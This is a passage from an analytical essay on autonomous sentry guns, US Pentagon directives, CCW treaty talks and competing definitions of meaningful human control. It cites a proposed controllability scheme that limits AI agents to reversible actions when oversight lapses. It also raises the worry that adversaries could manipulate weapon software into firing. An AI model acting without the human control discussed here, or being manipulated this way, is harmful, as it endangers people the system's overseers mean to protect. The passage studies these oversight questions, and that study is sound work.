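This vagueness is sensible because the right amount of human involvement differs between a ship's gun shooting at missiles and a gun facing a footpath, and a single rule for both would be either useless at sea or dangerous on land. But an undefined standard is also hard to violate. Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 wording in 2023 without clarifying it. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that oversaw the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

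### Which weapons need senior approval?

In practice, the directive controls autonomous weapons mainly through a review by senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. Before soldiers may use it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

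Among other things, the reviewers must verify that the weapon operates only within the time and area its commander intended, that its design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers must also have reviewed the weapon. These checks are useful for a sentry gun, although the Department of Defense sets no maximum error rate.

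The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons as those intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. These weapons skip this review if they have no autonomous mode. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. By the same logic, a gun would still be semi-autonomous if its operator selected five people walking together, but not if the operator selected "anyone who crosses the line".

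The definition lets the software control when the weapon fires once the operator has selected the target. A sentry gun could therefore count as semi-autonomous if an operator selected a man at the fence and the software fired 20 seconds later, by which time he might have put his hands up. When a gun is aimed at people, requiring approval of the target is thus a weaker safeguard than requiring approval of the shot.

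The exemption for supervised weapons that defend a base against equipment, or "materiel", also covers those that defend vehicles and ships with people on board. It applies only to sudden or massed attacks. In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption for weapons that protect its remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles and vessels, also only against materiel.

| Gun | Does the 2023 directive require senior review? |
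|---|---|
| Waits for an operator to select each person, and has no autonomous mode | No |
| Has an autonomous mode for use against people, which its owner plans to leave off | Yes |
| Fires by itself at incoming shells or drones under supervision | No |
| Fires by itself at incoming shells or drones without supervision | Yes |
| Fires by itself at people, with or without supervision | Yes |

The second row matters for a gun like the Super aEgis II, whose buyers can choose among several modes. The directive expressly requires approval for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A flow chart at the end is slightly less clear, because it includes the question of whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one. An official who relied on the chart alone might let a gun skip approval because nobody planned to use its automatic mode. The policy text is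 clearer and should prevail.

A local commander can't lawfully avoid the review by changing how a gun is used. The directive requires the heads of the military's regional and other major commands to make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover without specific approval. A base commander given a gun for use against drones would need that approval before setting it to fire automatically at people.

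### What changed for human targets

The 2012 directive let supervised autonomous weapons defend bases and ships without senior review, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The Department of Defense required senior officials to review any weapon outside this exemption, but they could approve it, so the directive did not ban automatic fire at people. The 2023 version drops the phrase about humans and instead limits the exemption to weapons that target materiel. A gun that selects people therefore still needs senior approval but is not banned.

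The newer wording makes the special treatment of people harder to notice. It also doesn't fix an old problem, which is that equipment often has people inside. An enemy army truck driven at the gate of a base is materiel, so the exemption in either version could plausibly cover a supervised gun that fired at it automatically. The driver would be in as much danger as someone the gun had selected directly. If the driver was trying to surrender, the software would have to detect that from the truck's movement.

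The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 version dropped that exclusion, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The safest reading is that a waiver can remove the need for the three senior officials' approval but not for the legal review.

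Outsiders can't tell how strictly the officials apply the review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (June 2026) said the Pentagon had disclosed little about which weapons go through it. The public does not know whether officials have ever approved or refused a gun that selects people as targets. Congress should know more, because a separate law requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

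### Pressure to move faster

The June 2026 memorandum calls for faster use of military AI and for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system can meet this definition whether a human approves each shot or only supervises and can intervene, so the memorandum does not instruct the Pentagon to require approval of each shot. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported concern among Democrats in Congress that the administration wanted to undermine safety protocols and human input.

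Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis, and warned that an adversary might cause an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. After an accident abroad, the host country might restrict American use of its bases. The concern about manipulation applies to sentry guns, since an enemy who learned what made the software fire could try to trigger it when the wrong person was in view.

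The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more precise in a draft defence bill it approved in June (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would write the existing review into law and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to record how each weapon selected its targets and keep a database of failures and near misses. The records would be especially useful to anyone investigating a death caused by a sentry gun.

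The Senate bill still would not require a human to approve each shot, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang notes that it would also give the Pentagon's testing office more work in a year when the proposed budget cut the office's funds by two-thirds. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon's judgment. In the summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

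A company has also tried to limit autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the AI developer Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon retaliated against it. The dispute shows that the government did not want a supplier's contract to be stricter than its own policy. It had little direct effect on sentry guns, which don't need a large language model to detect a person's body heat and aim.

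### Governments that make or might buy sentry guns

In UN talks, South Korea has expressed concern about weapons that remove meaningful human control, which could malfunction or leave a gap in accountability. It has also tried to protect research on civilian robots from new restrictions. In 2023 it joined the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada and Poland in proposing draft articles that would ban autonomous weapons that are designed to attack civilians or whose effects people can't control as the law of war requires. The proposal would not ban a weapon just for being designed to attack soldiers, so a gun like the Super aEgis II could remain legal with its automatic mode if its owner followed the law of war.

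Israel has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons and holds that existing law is enough. Its diplomats have also argued that these weapons might follow the law better than human soldiers do. The Israeli army is more cautious in practice, since its own guns on the Gaza fence fire only on a soldier's command. However, no treaty requires the army to keep a soldier in control.

Britain has repeatedly said that it does not have fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British policy as seeking "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The second phrase weakens the first, because someone has to decide what the context requires. "Context-appropriate" could mean a human command for every shot at a border and only supervision when a ship is under missile attack, which would be a reasonable policy.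 But Britain could also use the phrase to defend much looser control. NATO's principles are no more exact, requiring "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

Russia has argued in papers for the UN talks that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and that each state should decide how to control its own. It has accepted that control can include limits on targets, time and area, as well as a way to switch the weapon off. Some lawyers would require similar limits on a sentry gun's attacks, but Russia wants to choose the limits for itself.

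China supports a ban on only a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 paper, it defined an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that has all five of these features: it is lethal, works without any human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A sentry gun with an off switch would not be banned, even if it shot everyone who approached. Few armies would want a weapon they could never stop, so the proposal would prohibit very little that anyone plans to build.

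### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021, the ICRC called on states to adopt a much broader prohibition. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and the design or use of any autonomous weapon to apply force against people. States could keep other autonomous weapons only if they attacked nothing but objects that are military by nature, operated for a limited time and over a limited area without civilians, and had a human able to intervene and switch them off.

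A Phalanx defending a warship could probably meet those conditions. The ban would not cover a sentry gun that waited for approval of each shot, because it would not count as autonomous. A gun that fired at people by itself would be illegal everywhere, including in a cleared strip during an invasion.

The ICRC and the Pentagon distinguish between people and objects as targets in much the same way. American policy requires senior officials' approval for weapons that select people, whereas the ICRC proposal would prohibit them.

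Part of the case for the stricter rule is that people differ from missiles. A soldier can surrender or be wounded from one second to the next, and a farmer can look like a soldier. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine decide who dies. The main drawback is that an army facing a massed assault could not use its guns once their operators had been killed, even if every person in view were an attacker. A second control room and nearby troops can reduce this risk but not remove it.

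Another problem with the ICRC's proposal is that it might allow an autonomous weapon to attack a crewed vehicle such as a tank, which is military by nature, and kill the crew. That is defensible because a tank is much easier to identify than a person's intentions, and its crew can usually be reached only through the tank. But it means the rule can't guarantee that machines never kill people without approval.

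### How the Geneva talks lost their treaty

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of an instrument by the convention's review conference in 2026, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The group revised a single draft after each meeting.

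By 2025 the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining two terms whose supporters had long disagreed. The United States favoured "judgement", which a commander can exercise before switching the weapon on. Many supporters of a treaty favoured "control", which suggests that people can still affect what the weapon does. The draft also listed practical measures, including limits on targets, duration and area, and a way to intervene. It did not adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, so it would not have ruled out a sentry gun firing automatically at soldiers.

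In September 2025, 42 states declared that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations. A year later, the experts adopted a much weaker report. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report "heavily watered-down" and blames Russia and the United States for gradually weakening the text.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish negotiating within a year. But the CCW decides by consensus, so in practice a single state can block a decision.

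The proposal narrowed over the last two days. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. The text now included alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol", and new rules would be added only "where necessary", since the main purpose would be to clarify existing law. On Friday afternoon delegates considered a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand, according to Løvold. Supporters of a treaty later accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

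Early on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and both were removed within about 90 minutes. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

Løvold supports a treaty, and the article's title blames the United States and Russia equally. But the account of the final night attributes the specific objections to Russia, whose delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had not authorised it to accept any negotiations. The talks were closed, so outsiders can't easily check how much each country contributed to the result.

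### Why the objectors object

Russia's main argument in its earlier papers is that a new treaty is unnecessary because humanitarian law already applies. The law does apply, and a commander who switches on a sentry gun today must distinguish fighters from civilians and take precautions. But lawyers who accept those duties still disagree about whether the commander can fulfil them hours before the gun fires. A treaty could settle that question even if it added no new principle.

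Russia and the United States have also argued that autonomy can make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians. In a 2018 paper for the talks, the United States maintained that machines mainly needed to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and resisted making "human control" the test. That standard works well for a ship's missile defence, where the commander intends to destroy whatever is flying at the ship. At a fence, the commander may intend to stop attackers, but the gun has to act on a description of them and could fire on a lost farmer who fits it.

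Competition gives both governments another motive. The June memorandum says America's rivals have continued to develop autonomous military technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Congressional Research Service reports that some senior American defence leaders think the country may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A treaty that only some countries obeyed would not remove this fear. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a gun that needs approval to fire can look identical to one that does not.

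Campaigners reply that delay is also harmful. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty, argued after the conference that armies were already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield. Earlier reports that drones in Ukraine had killed people without human approval also strengthen the case for acting soon, though they don't settle what the rules for tower-mounted guns should be.

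Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate it elsewhere, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That would avoid the veto and let them adopt the ICRC's prohibition in full. But South Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States stayed out of the mine treaty, and they might well stay out of this one. The new treaty would then bind few of the countries that make sentry guns, though it could bind some of their customers. It might also discourage makers from advertising an automatic mode, as the mine ban has made mines harder to sell.

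### Drones, people and the same gun

A small drone first seen 500 metres away and flying at 30 metres a second arrives in about 17 seconds, about as long as the missile takes from 5 km. The case for automatic defence against missiles therefore also applies to many drones, which carry nobody on board. A supervised gun that shoots down drones at an American base can already be exempt from the directive's senior review.

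The Pentagon wants to buy such weapons faster. In October 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a directive on countering drones, and a spokesperson said the responsible task force would not tolerate slow bureaucracy (Vincent, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026). A corrected version in November aimed to reform the lengthy approval of weapons that can take out drones, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). The reform is reasonable when drones are killing soldiers, but it also means that bases may soon have many more guns with working automatic modes.

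Many of these guns, like the Bullfrog, can also hit people. As on the *El Paso*, such a gun could select the right target, such as a drone flying low along a road, and hit a person behind it. When a soldier launches a small drone by hand, the gun can hardly shoot at the drone in its first second of flight without shooting at the soldier.

Engineers built Phalanx to stop missiles, but the US Navy later added a thermal camera and a mode for use against small boats, which have people on board. In that mode, an operator uses the camera to find and identify the boat. The Navy did not simply extend the gun's automatic mode to crewed targets, which is a good precedent for a gun that guards a fence against both drones and intruders.

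American policy is unclear on whether a gun needs senior review if it fires automatically at drones under supervision but waits for an operator to select each human target. Read literally, the policy requires the review, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode. But an official in a hurry might reasonably think the gun is exempt, because its automatic mode is only for drones and each use might seem exempt on its own.

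The ICRC's proposal covers the gun more simply, since it would prohibit using an autonomous weapon against people even if its designers meant it to target only drones. An army would still have to ensure that the software kept the gun from firing at people. If the software misclassified a man carrying a drone as a drone in flight, the gun would fire at him without approval, even though everyone involved intended it to shoot only at objects.

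## Can an automatic mode be under meaningful human control?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons. In 2013 the British government was promising to keep every weapon under human control. Yet its defence ministry had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be a small technical step and could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that somebody always sets an autonomous weapon's parameters, so a promise of "human control" ruled out very little. The group wanted control to be meaningful and to cover each individual attack.

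Two months later, a British minister, Alistair Burt, gave the opposing view. He told Parliament that a few defensive systems could already operate in an automatic mode, but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Much of the later argument is about whether setting the parameters is enough for meaningful human control.

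### Four accounts of control

In 2013, Article 36 set three conditions for each attack. The people responsible need enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 (2015) added that control requires more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

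In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), the roboticist Noel Sharkey says the operator should know the scene, notice changes, think actively about the attack, have time to deliberate and be able to stop it quickly. He argues that people in a hurry accept the first explanation that fits. For example, they might see a man firing a rifle and assume he is an enemy, when looking around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats.

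Sharkey therefore rejects giving the operator only a short time to veto a shot. He also rejects letting software select the target while a human only approves it, which is how most sentry guns work. He relies on an experiment in which people supervising Tomahawk missiles did significantly worse when the computer's recommendations were wrong. Later studies of trained soldiers found less automation bias, so rejecting this kind of approval altogether seems too strong. But his conditions describe well what an operator should do before approving a shot.

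In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their actions. They set two conditions for meaningful human control, "tracking" and "tracing". Tracking means that the whole system, people and machine together, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Their example of a system that fails this condition is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

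Tracing requires at least one person who both understands what the system can do and knows that others will hold them responsible for it. Suppose an engineer knows that a sentry gun can't detect a white flag at night, but thinks only the army is responsible for how the gun is used. The captain who switches it on accepts responsibility, but believes it can detect the flag. Nobody then meets both parts of the condition, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say the gun is outside meaningful human control.

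Wood (2026) thinks a commander can control a weapon entirely through limits set beforehand. A thermostat keeps a room at the temperature its user wants without anyone watching it. Likewise, a commander can choose a weapon's sensors, target profile, area and hours. If an anti-tank weapon can't tell a tank from a bulldozer, the commander can keep it away from building sites. Wood argues that requiring direct human control over individual attacks is a disguised ban, which would also rule out existing missile defences.

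His account can be strict about operators, though. An operator who simply defers to a machine's recommendation has, in his terms, offloaded their will to it and has no meaningful control. Wood and Sharkey disagree about autonomous weapons, but both would object to a soldier approving every "hostile" label.

States have combined these ideas. According to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report lists limits on targets, duration and area, as well as human judgment and the ability to interrupt or deactivate the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) suggest "if-then" rules that would set the required level of control based on the weapon's mission, location and way of working. Under such rules, a warship's crew could leave more to the machine than a border guard could.

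### Veto against approval

A veto and an approval look similar when the operator is paying attention. They differ when the operator is asleep, busy or unsure and does not respond, because a system with a veto fires unless the operator stops it, while a system that requires approval holds its fire.

In the earlier example of a quiet border, the software produced 100 false "hostile" labels and 10 true ones. Suppose the operator never gets to one request in 20, and judges the rest equally well whether the gun needs approval or the operator only has a veto. The gun holds fire on the missed requests if it needs approval, but fires on all of them under a veto. The veto system therefore shoots about five more harmless people and stops an average of 0.5 more attackers. In the invasion example, with 50 false labels and 4,950 true ones, it shoots two or three more harmless people and stops about 250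 more attackers.

A veto is therefore a very bad arrangement for ordinary nights, though a tempting one during an invasion. Allowing more time to veto helps an operator who is slow, but not one who has fallen asleep, and the system still fires if the operator can't decide. Sharkey objects that a veto undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians, since the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. This objection applies whether the operator has ten seconds or ten minutes.

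### Five automatic modes

The table applies the four accounts to five things a sentry gun might do automatically. The columns follow Article 36, Sharkey, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and Wood, in that order. None of these writers judged the five modes, so the answers are inferred from their conditions for meaningful human control.

| Automatic mode | Control over each attack | Deliberation on each target | Tracking and tracing | Limits set beforehand |
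|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand surrender, then ask an operator | Yes | Yes, if the operator deliberates before any shot | Yes, if the operator knows what silence can mean | Yes |
| Sound an alarm and hold fire | Yes | Yes | Yes, if guards can respond | Yes |
| Fire unless vetoed within a set time | No | No | Depends on the time and the view | Yes, for a short and limited use |
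| Fire if no surrender is detected | No | No | No, if the commander wants only attackers shot | Only if the commander can foresee who will be shot |

Automatic warnings and demands easily meet the test of meaningful human control because a mistaken one can usually be undone. If the gun orders a farmer to put his hands up, an operator can apologise over the loudspeaker and let him go. The mistake isn't always harmless, since a frightened person might run into a minefield, but a shot can't be undone at all. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) builds this difference into a scheme for controlling military AI. When human control weakens past a certain point, the software may take only reversible actions. Under that rule, a sentry gun whose operator had stopped paying attention could still issue warnings and demands, but it couldn't shoot.

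The most important thing about an automatic demand is what the system does if the person doesn't comply. After playing the same recording, "Drop your weapon and raise your hands", a system might call the control room, where a human will consider the person's response. It might instead fire when a timer runs out, in which case playing the recording starts a countdown to an attack. To show that its automatic demands are under human control, an army must also show what the gun does when the time to comply runs out.

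Even when an operator takes over, the demand to surrender can affect the operator's decision. If the screen shows "refused to surrender", the operator may read hostility into someone who is deaf or didn't understand. Sharkey describes how people invent intentions to fit fragments of evidence, for example by mistaking men loading muckrakes onto a truck for men loading rifles. A more accurate message would be "demand played, no response detected". Operators would also need training in the ordinary reasons for silence, so the tracking and tracing answer is conditional.

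Sounding an alarm and holding fire can still be the wrong response, because a commander also has strong reasons to protect the people behind the fence. If attackers reach a barracks while the gun only tracks them, the system has failed to respond to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look at the whole system and not only the gun, so the alarm would solve the problem if guards heard it and were near enough to act on it.

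The group Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several targets, but it says control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration. People who approach a fence hours apart, for different reasons, plainly each need that consideration. A supporter of the timed veto therefore can't satisfy the group by calling the whole night one attack, which the commander starts by switching the gun on.

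Under the tracking account, an operator with a clear picture and ten minutes to veto could make the whole system respond to what the targeted person is doing, but no operator could do this with a blurred image and two seconds. The operator's reliability matters as much as the length of the veto window. Wood would accept a veto more readily, because he allows even unsupervised weapons if their limits are tight enough.

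A gun that fires whenever its software detects no surrender fails the tracking condition for the same reason as the wolf detector. The commander wants to stop attackers, but the gun responds to whether someone's hands are up, and recognizing surrender more accurately wouldn't change that.

An exception is a commander who wants to kill everyone who doesn't surrender, because the gun would do exactly that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone can have meaningful control over a weapon and use it for an unlawful attack. Wood likewise says that a soldier who fires blindly into the air controls the rifle but uses it criminally. So even a mode that passes these tests may be wrong to use. A commander who leaves such a gun on for a month also can't foresee who will walk up to it, so this use would probably fail even Wood's test.

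### The closed-zone argument

Velez-Green makes the best case for letting a supervised gun fire without approval, because he considers the people a war would kill. Leaders often start wars when they expect to gain something and think they have a good chance of winning. South Korea has to hold a 250 km line until reinforcements arrive, and Seoul is only about 56 km behind it. If guns that fire without approval hold that line better, North Korea has less reason to attack.

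He limits the proposal to guns that are fixed in place and too short-ranged to strike far into the neighbouring country. An operator could stop a gun with a remote signal or a switch on the gun. He would not put such guns on the US-Mexico border, where most people who cross are no military threat. But he argues that anyone who comes within range in the Korean zone can reasonably be presumed to be a combatant.

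The numbers can strongly support this argument. Suppose automatic fire killed one harmless person a year, and a war would kill 100,000 people. The automatic mode would, on average, save more lives than it took if it cut the yearly chance of war by more than one in 100,000.

But nobody can measure an effect this small, or even be sure of its direction. If a gun killed a North Korean soldier who had strayed over the line, the chance of war could rise by as much. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) quotes the physicist Jürgen Altmann's warning that autonomous weapons on both sides would create "strong pressures for fast attack". That worry is weaker for guns that can't move and reach only 800 metres, but there is still a risk that they turn an accident into a battle.

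The deterrence argument also conflicts with Velez-Green's own view that South Korea could not have admitted to an automatic mode. A mode that North Korea doesn't know about can't deter it. Rumours might deter it a little, but an army that wanted the full effect would have to announce that its guns could kill without approval.

A sentry gun that normally waits for approval can still deter a North Korean invasion if a commander can switch it to automatic when an assault begins. Leaving it on automatic every night would help only in the first minutes of a surprise attack, before anyone had changed the setting. That benefit is much smaller than the advantage of having the guns at all.

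Civilians do live in the zone, in the South Korean farming village of Daeseong-dong in its southern half, so the claim that it contains none is wrong. A gun could be placed well away from the village, so this error alone doesn't defeat the argument, but it shows how easily a general description of a place can mislead whoever sets the weapon's limits.

Defectors are a bigger problem. The risk depends on who comes in front of the gun, even though most refugees leave North Korea through China, as Velez-Green says. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier got across the zone and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. His case shows that human guards can miss someone completely, but a gun programmed to treat everyone as an enemy could have shot him if it had detected him.

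The army's own soldiers also enter the zone, where a land mine injured three of them in October 2026. Commanders can switch off the guns before a patrol, but the patrol's safety then depends on someone remembering to do so and on the patrol returning by the planned route.

Conditions can also change after the commander has checked them. A flood may knock down a fence, or a ceasefire may begin while the guns are still on. Most worryingly, a war or a collapse of the North Korean government could send crowds of refugees south. The zone might then contain the most civilians when the army would be most likely to choose automatic fire.

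Clearing a zone can also change the rules for people inside it. Brehm, writing for Article 36 in 2019, warns that people in such a "danger zone" may have to show that they are not targets, when the attacker should have to show that they are. This would be hard for a lost farmer 800 metres from the gun.

Velez-Green says that an operator who stopped the gun after its first mistake would at least prevent a massacre. This is a fair argument for supervision, but the operator's intervention would come too late for a defector who arrives alone.

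### Does it matter who decides if the target is an attacker?

Some critics would object to an automatic mode even if everyone in the zone were an attacker. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, because killing can be justified only if a person has considered the reasons for it. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that people must "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported. He also argued that letting a weapon act on sensor data alone treats a human being as an object, with nobody to ask whether the death is necessary.

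Brehm's paper for Article 36 separates the objection to how the killing happens from the fear of shooting the wrong people. One writer quoted there says the targets "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Better software can reduce mistakes, but it can't resolve that objection.

Wood replies that machines carry out a process that a human chose and don't decide anything themselves, including who lives and dies. This is a good answer to the idea that a machine has taken power over someone's life, but a weaker answer to Asaro's complaint, because the human who chose the process may never have thought about the person it killed.

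Another reply is that ordinary weapons kill people whom nobody has considered individually. An artillery crew may fire at a map reference without seeing anyone there. If an automatic sentry gun violates human dignity for this reason, much of normal warfare seems to violate it too. Asaro's supporters can answer that the crew at least has a reason to attack that place at that moment. So does a commander who sets a gun to automatic for two hours against an assault, but not one who leaves it on for a month.

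A defender of automatic fire could also argue that people care more about staying alive than about who decides their death. If the gun killed fewer harmless people on its own than with an operator, requiring an operator would lead to more of these deaths. This is a powerful argument if the gun does kill fewer harmless people on its own, but no test of sentry guns has shown that it does.

The dignity objection also applies to careless operators, because someone who approves a shot after glancing at a label for two seconds has hardly considered the person being targeted. Meeting the objection requires the operator to consider that person carefully before killing them, and requiring a button press doesn't guarantee this. The objection has little force against an automatic warning, which gives a person a chance to avoid being hurt.

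### Should the phrase go?

The UN experts have switched to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2026) was willing to work with the new wording, and in September urged states to keep the draft paragraph that spelled out its components. Stop Killer Robots kept using "meaningful". Wood thinks the wording changed more because of political fatigue with the old phrase than because of a new idea.

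In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) prefer "command" to "control" as the standard. They argue that "control" implies managing every small step, which will hold armies back as machines become more capable. Under command, a leader states the purpose and limits of a mission and trusts subordinates to use their initiative. That works with soldiers because a soldier ordered to protect a barracks can see that a woman carrying a child isn't attacking it. A sentry gun that works from a target profile lacks the understanding that would justify this trust. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" when asking whether machines can meet several principles of command.

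In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) proposes replacing "meaningful" with "mindful" because, he argues, an army can satisfy the current idea with a checklist and a stop switch that nobody touches. A mindful operator is present, undistracted and aware of any fatigue or bias. The gun's interface could help by making the operator confirm from another source that no civilians are near the target. This standard would rule out both a veto mode that keeps running while the operator sleeps and approval given out of habit. Holland Michel calls mindfulness measurable, but "mindful" is hardly easier to define than "meaningful".

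Two papers from 2026 try to quantify human control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* uses a score with illustrative weights of 0.25 for understanding the system, 0.25 for predicting its behaviour, 0.30 for being able to override it, 0.10 for having time to intervene and 0.10 for being able to audit its decisions afterwards.

A sentry gun shows the weakness of adding scores together. Suppose its owners understand and predict it perfectly, and it has a reliable stop button and a complete log, but the veto period is too short for anyone to use. It scores 0 on time and 1 on everything else, for a total of 0.90. Override arguably should also score 0, because nobody has time to press the button. That lowers the total to 0.60, which is still high for a gun that nobody can stop.

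Sahoo avoids this by taking the lowest of six measures as the overall score, so several strengths can't offset one serious weakness. By that rule, the gun with the unusable veto scores 0. Sahoo designed the measures for AI agents that interpret orders and make plans, and several don't suit a sentry gun. One that does is how recently the operator and the machine checked in with each other.

Suppose an operator must confirm the gun's status every ten minutes. Sahoo's formula gives a score of 1 minus the fraction of that time already used. After five minutes the score is 0.5, which allows the software to take only reversible actions, so the gun could warn but not fire. After nine minutes it is 0.1, and the gun must go into a predefined safe state and do nothing by itself. Nobody has calibrated these thresholds for a real weapon, and an army would have to decide whether the safe state should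 stop even recorded warnings.

The check-in shows only that somebody pressed a button recently. An army could use the planted false alarms described earlier to test whether that person was thinking. An operator who refuses 99 of 100 false alarms is probably studying the pictures, but one who approves 60 of them isn't exercising meaningful control.
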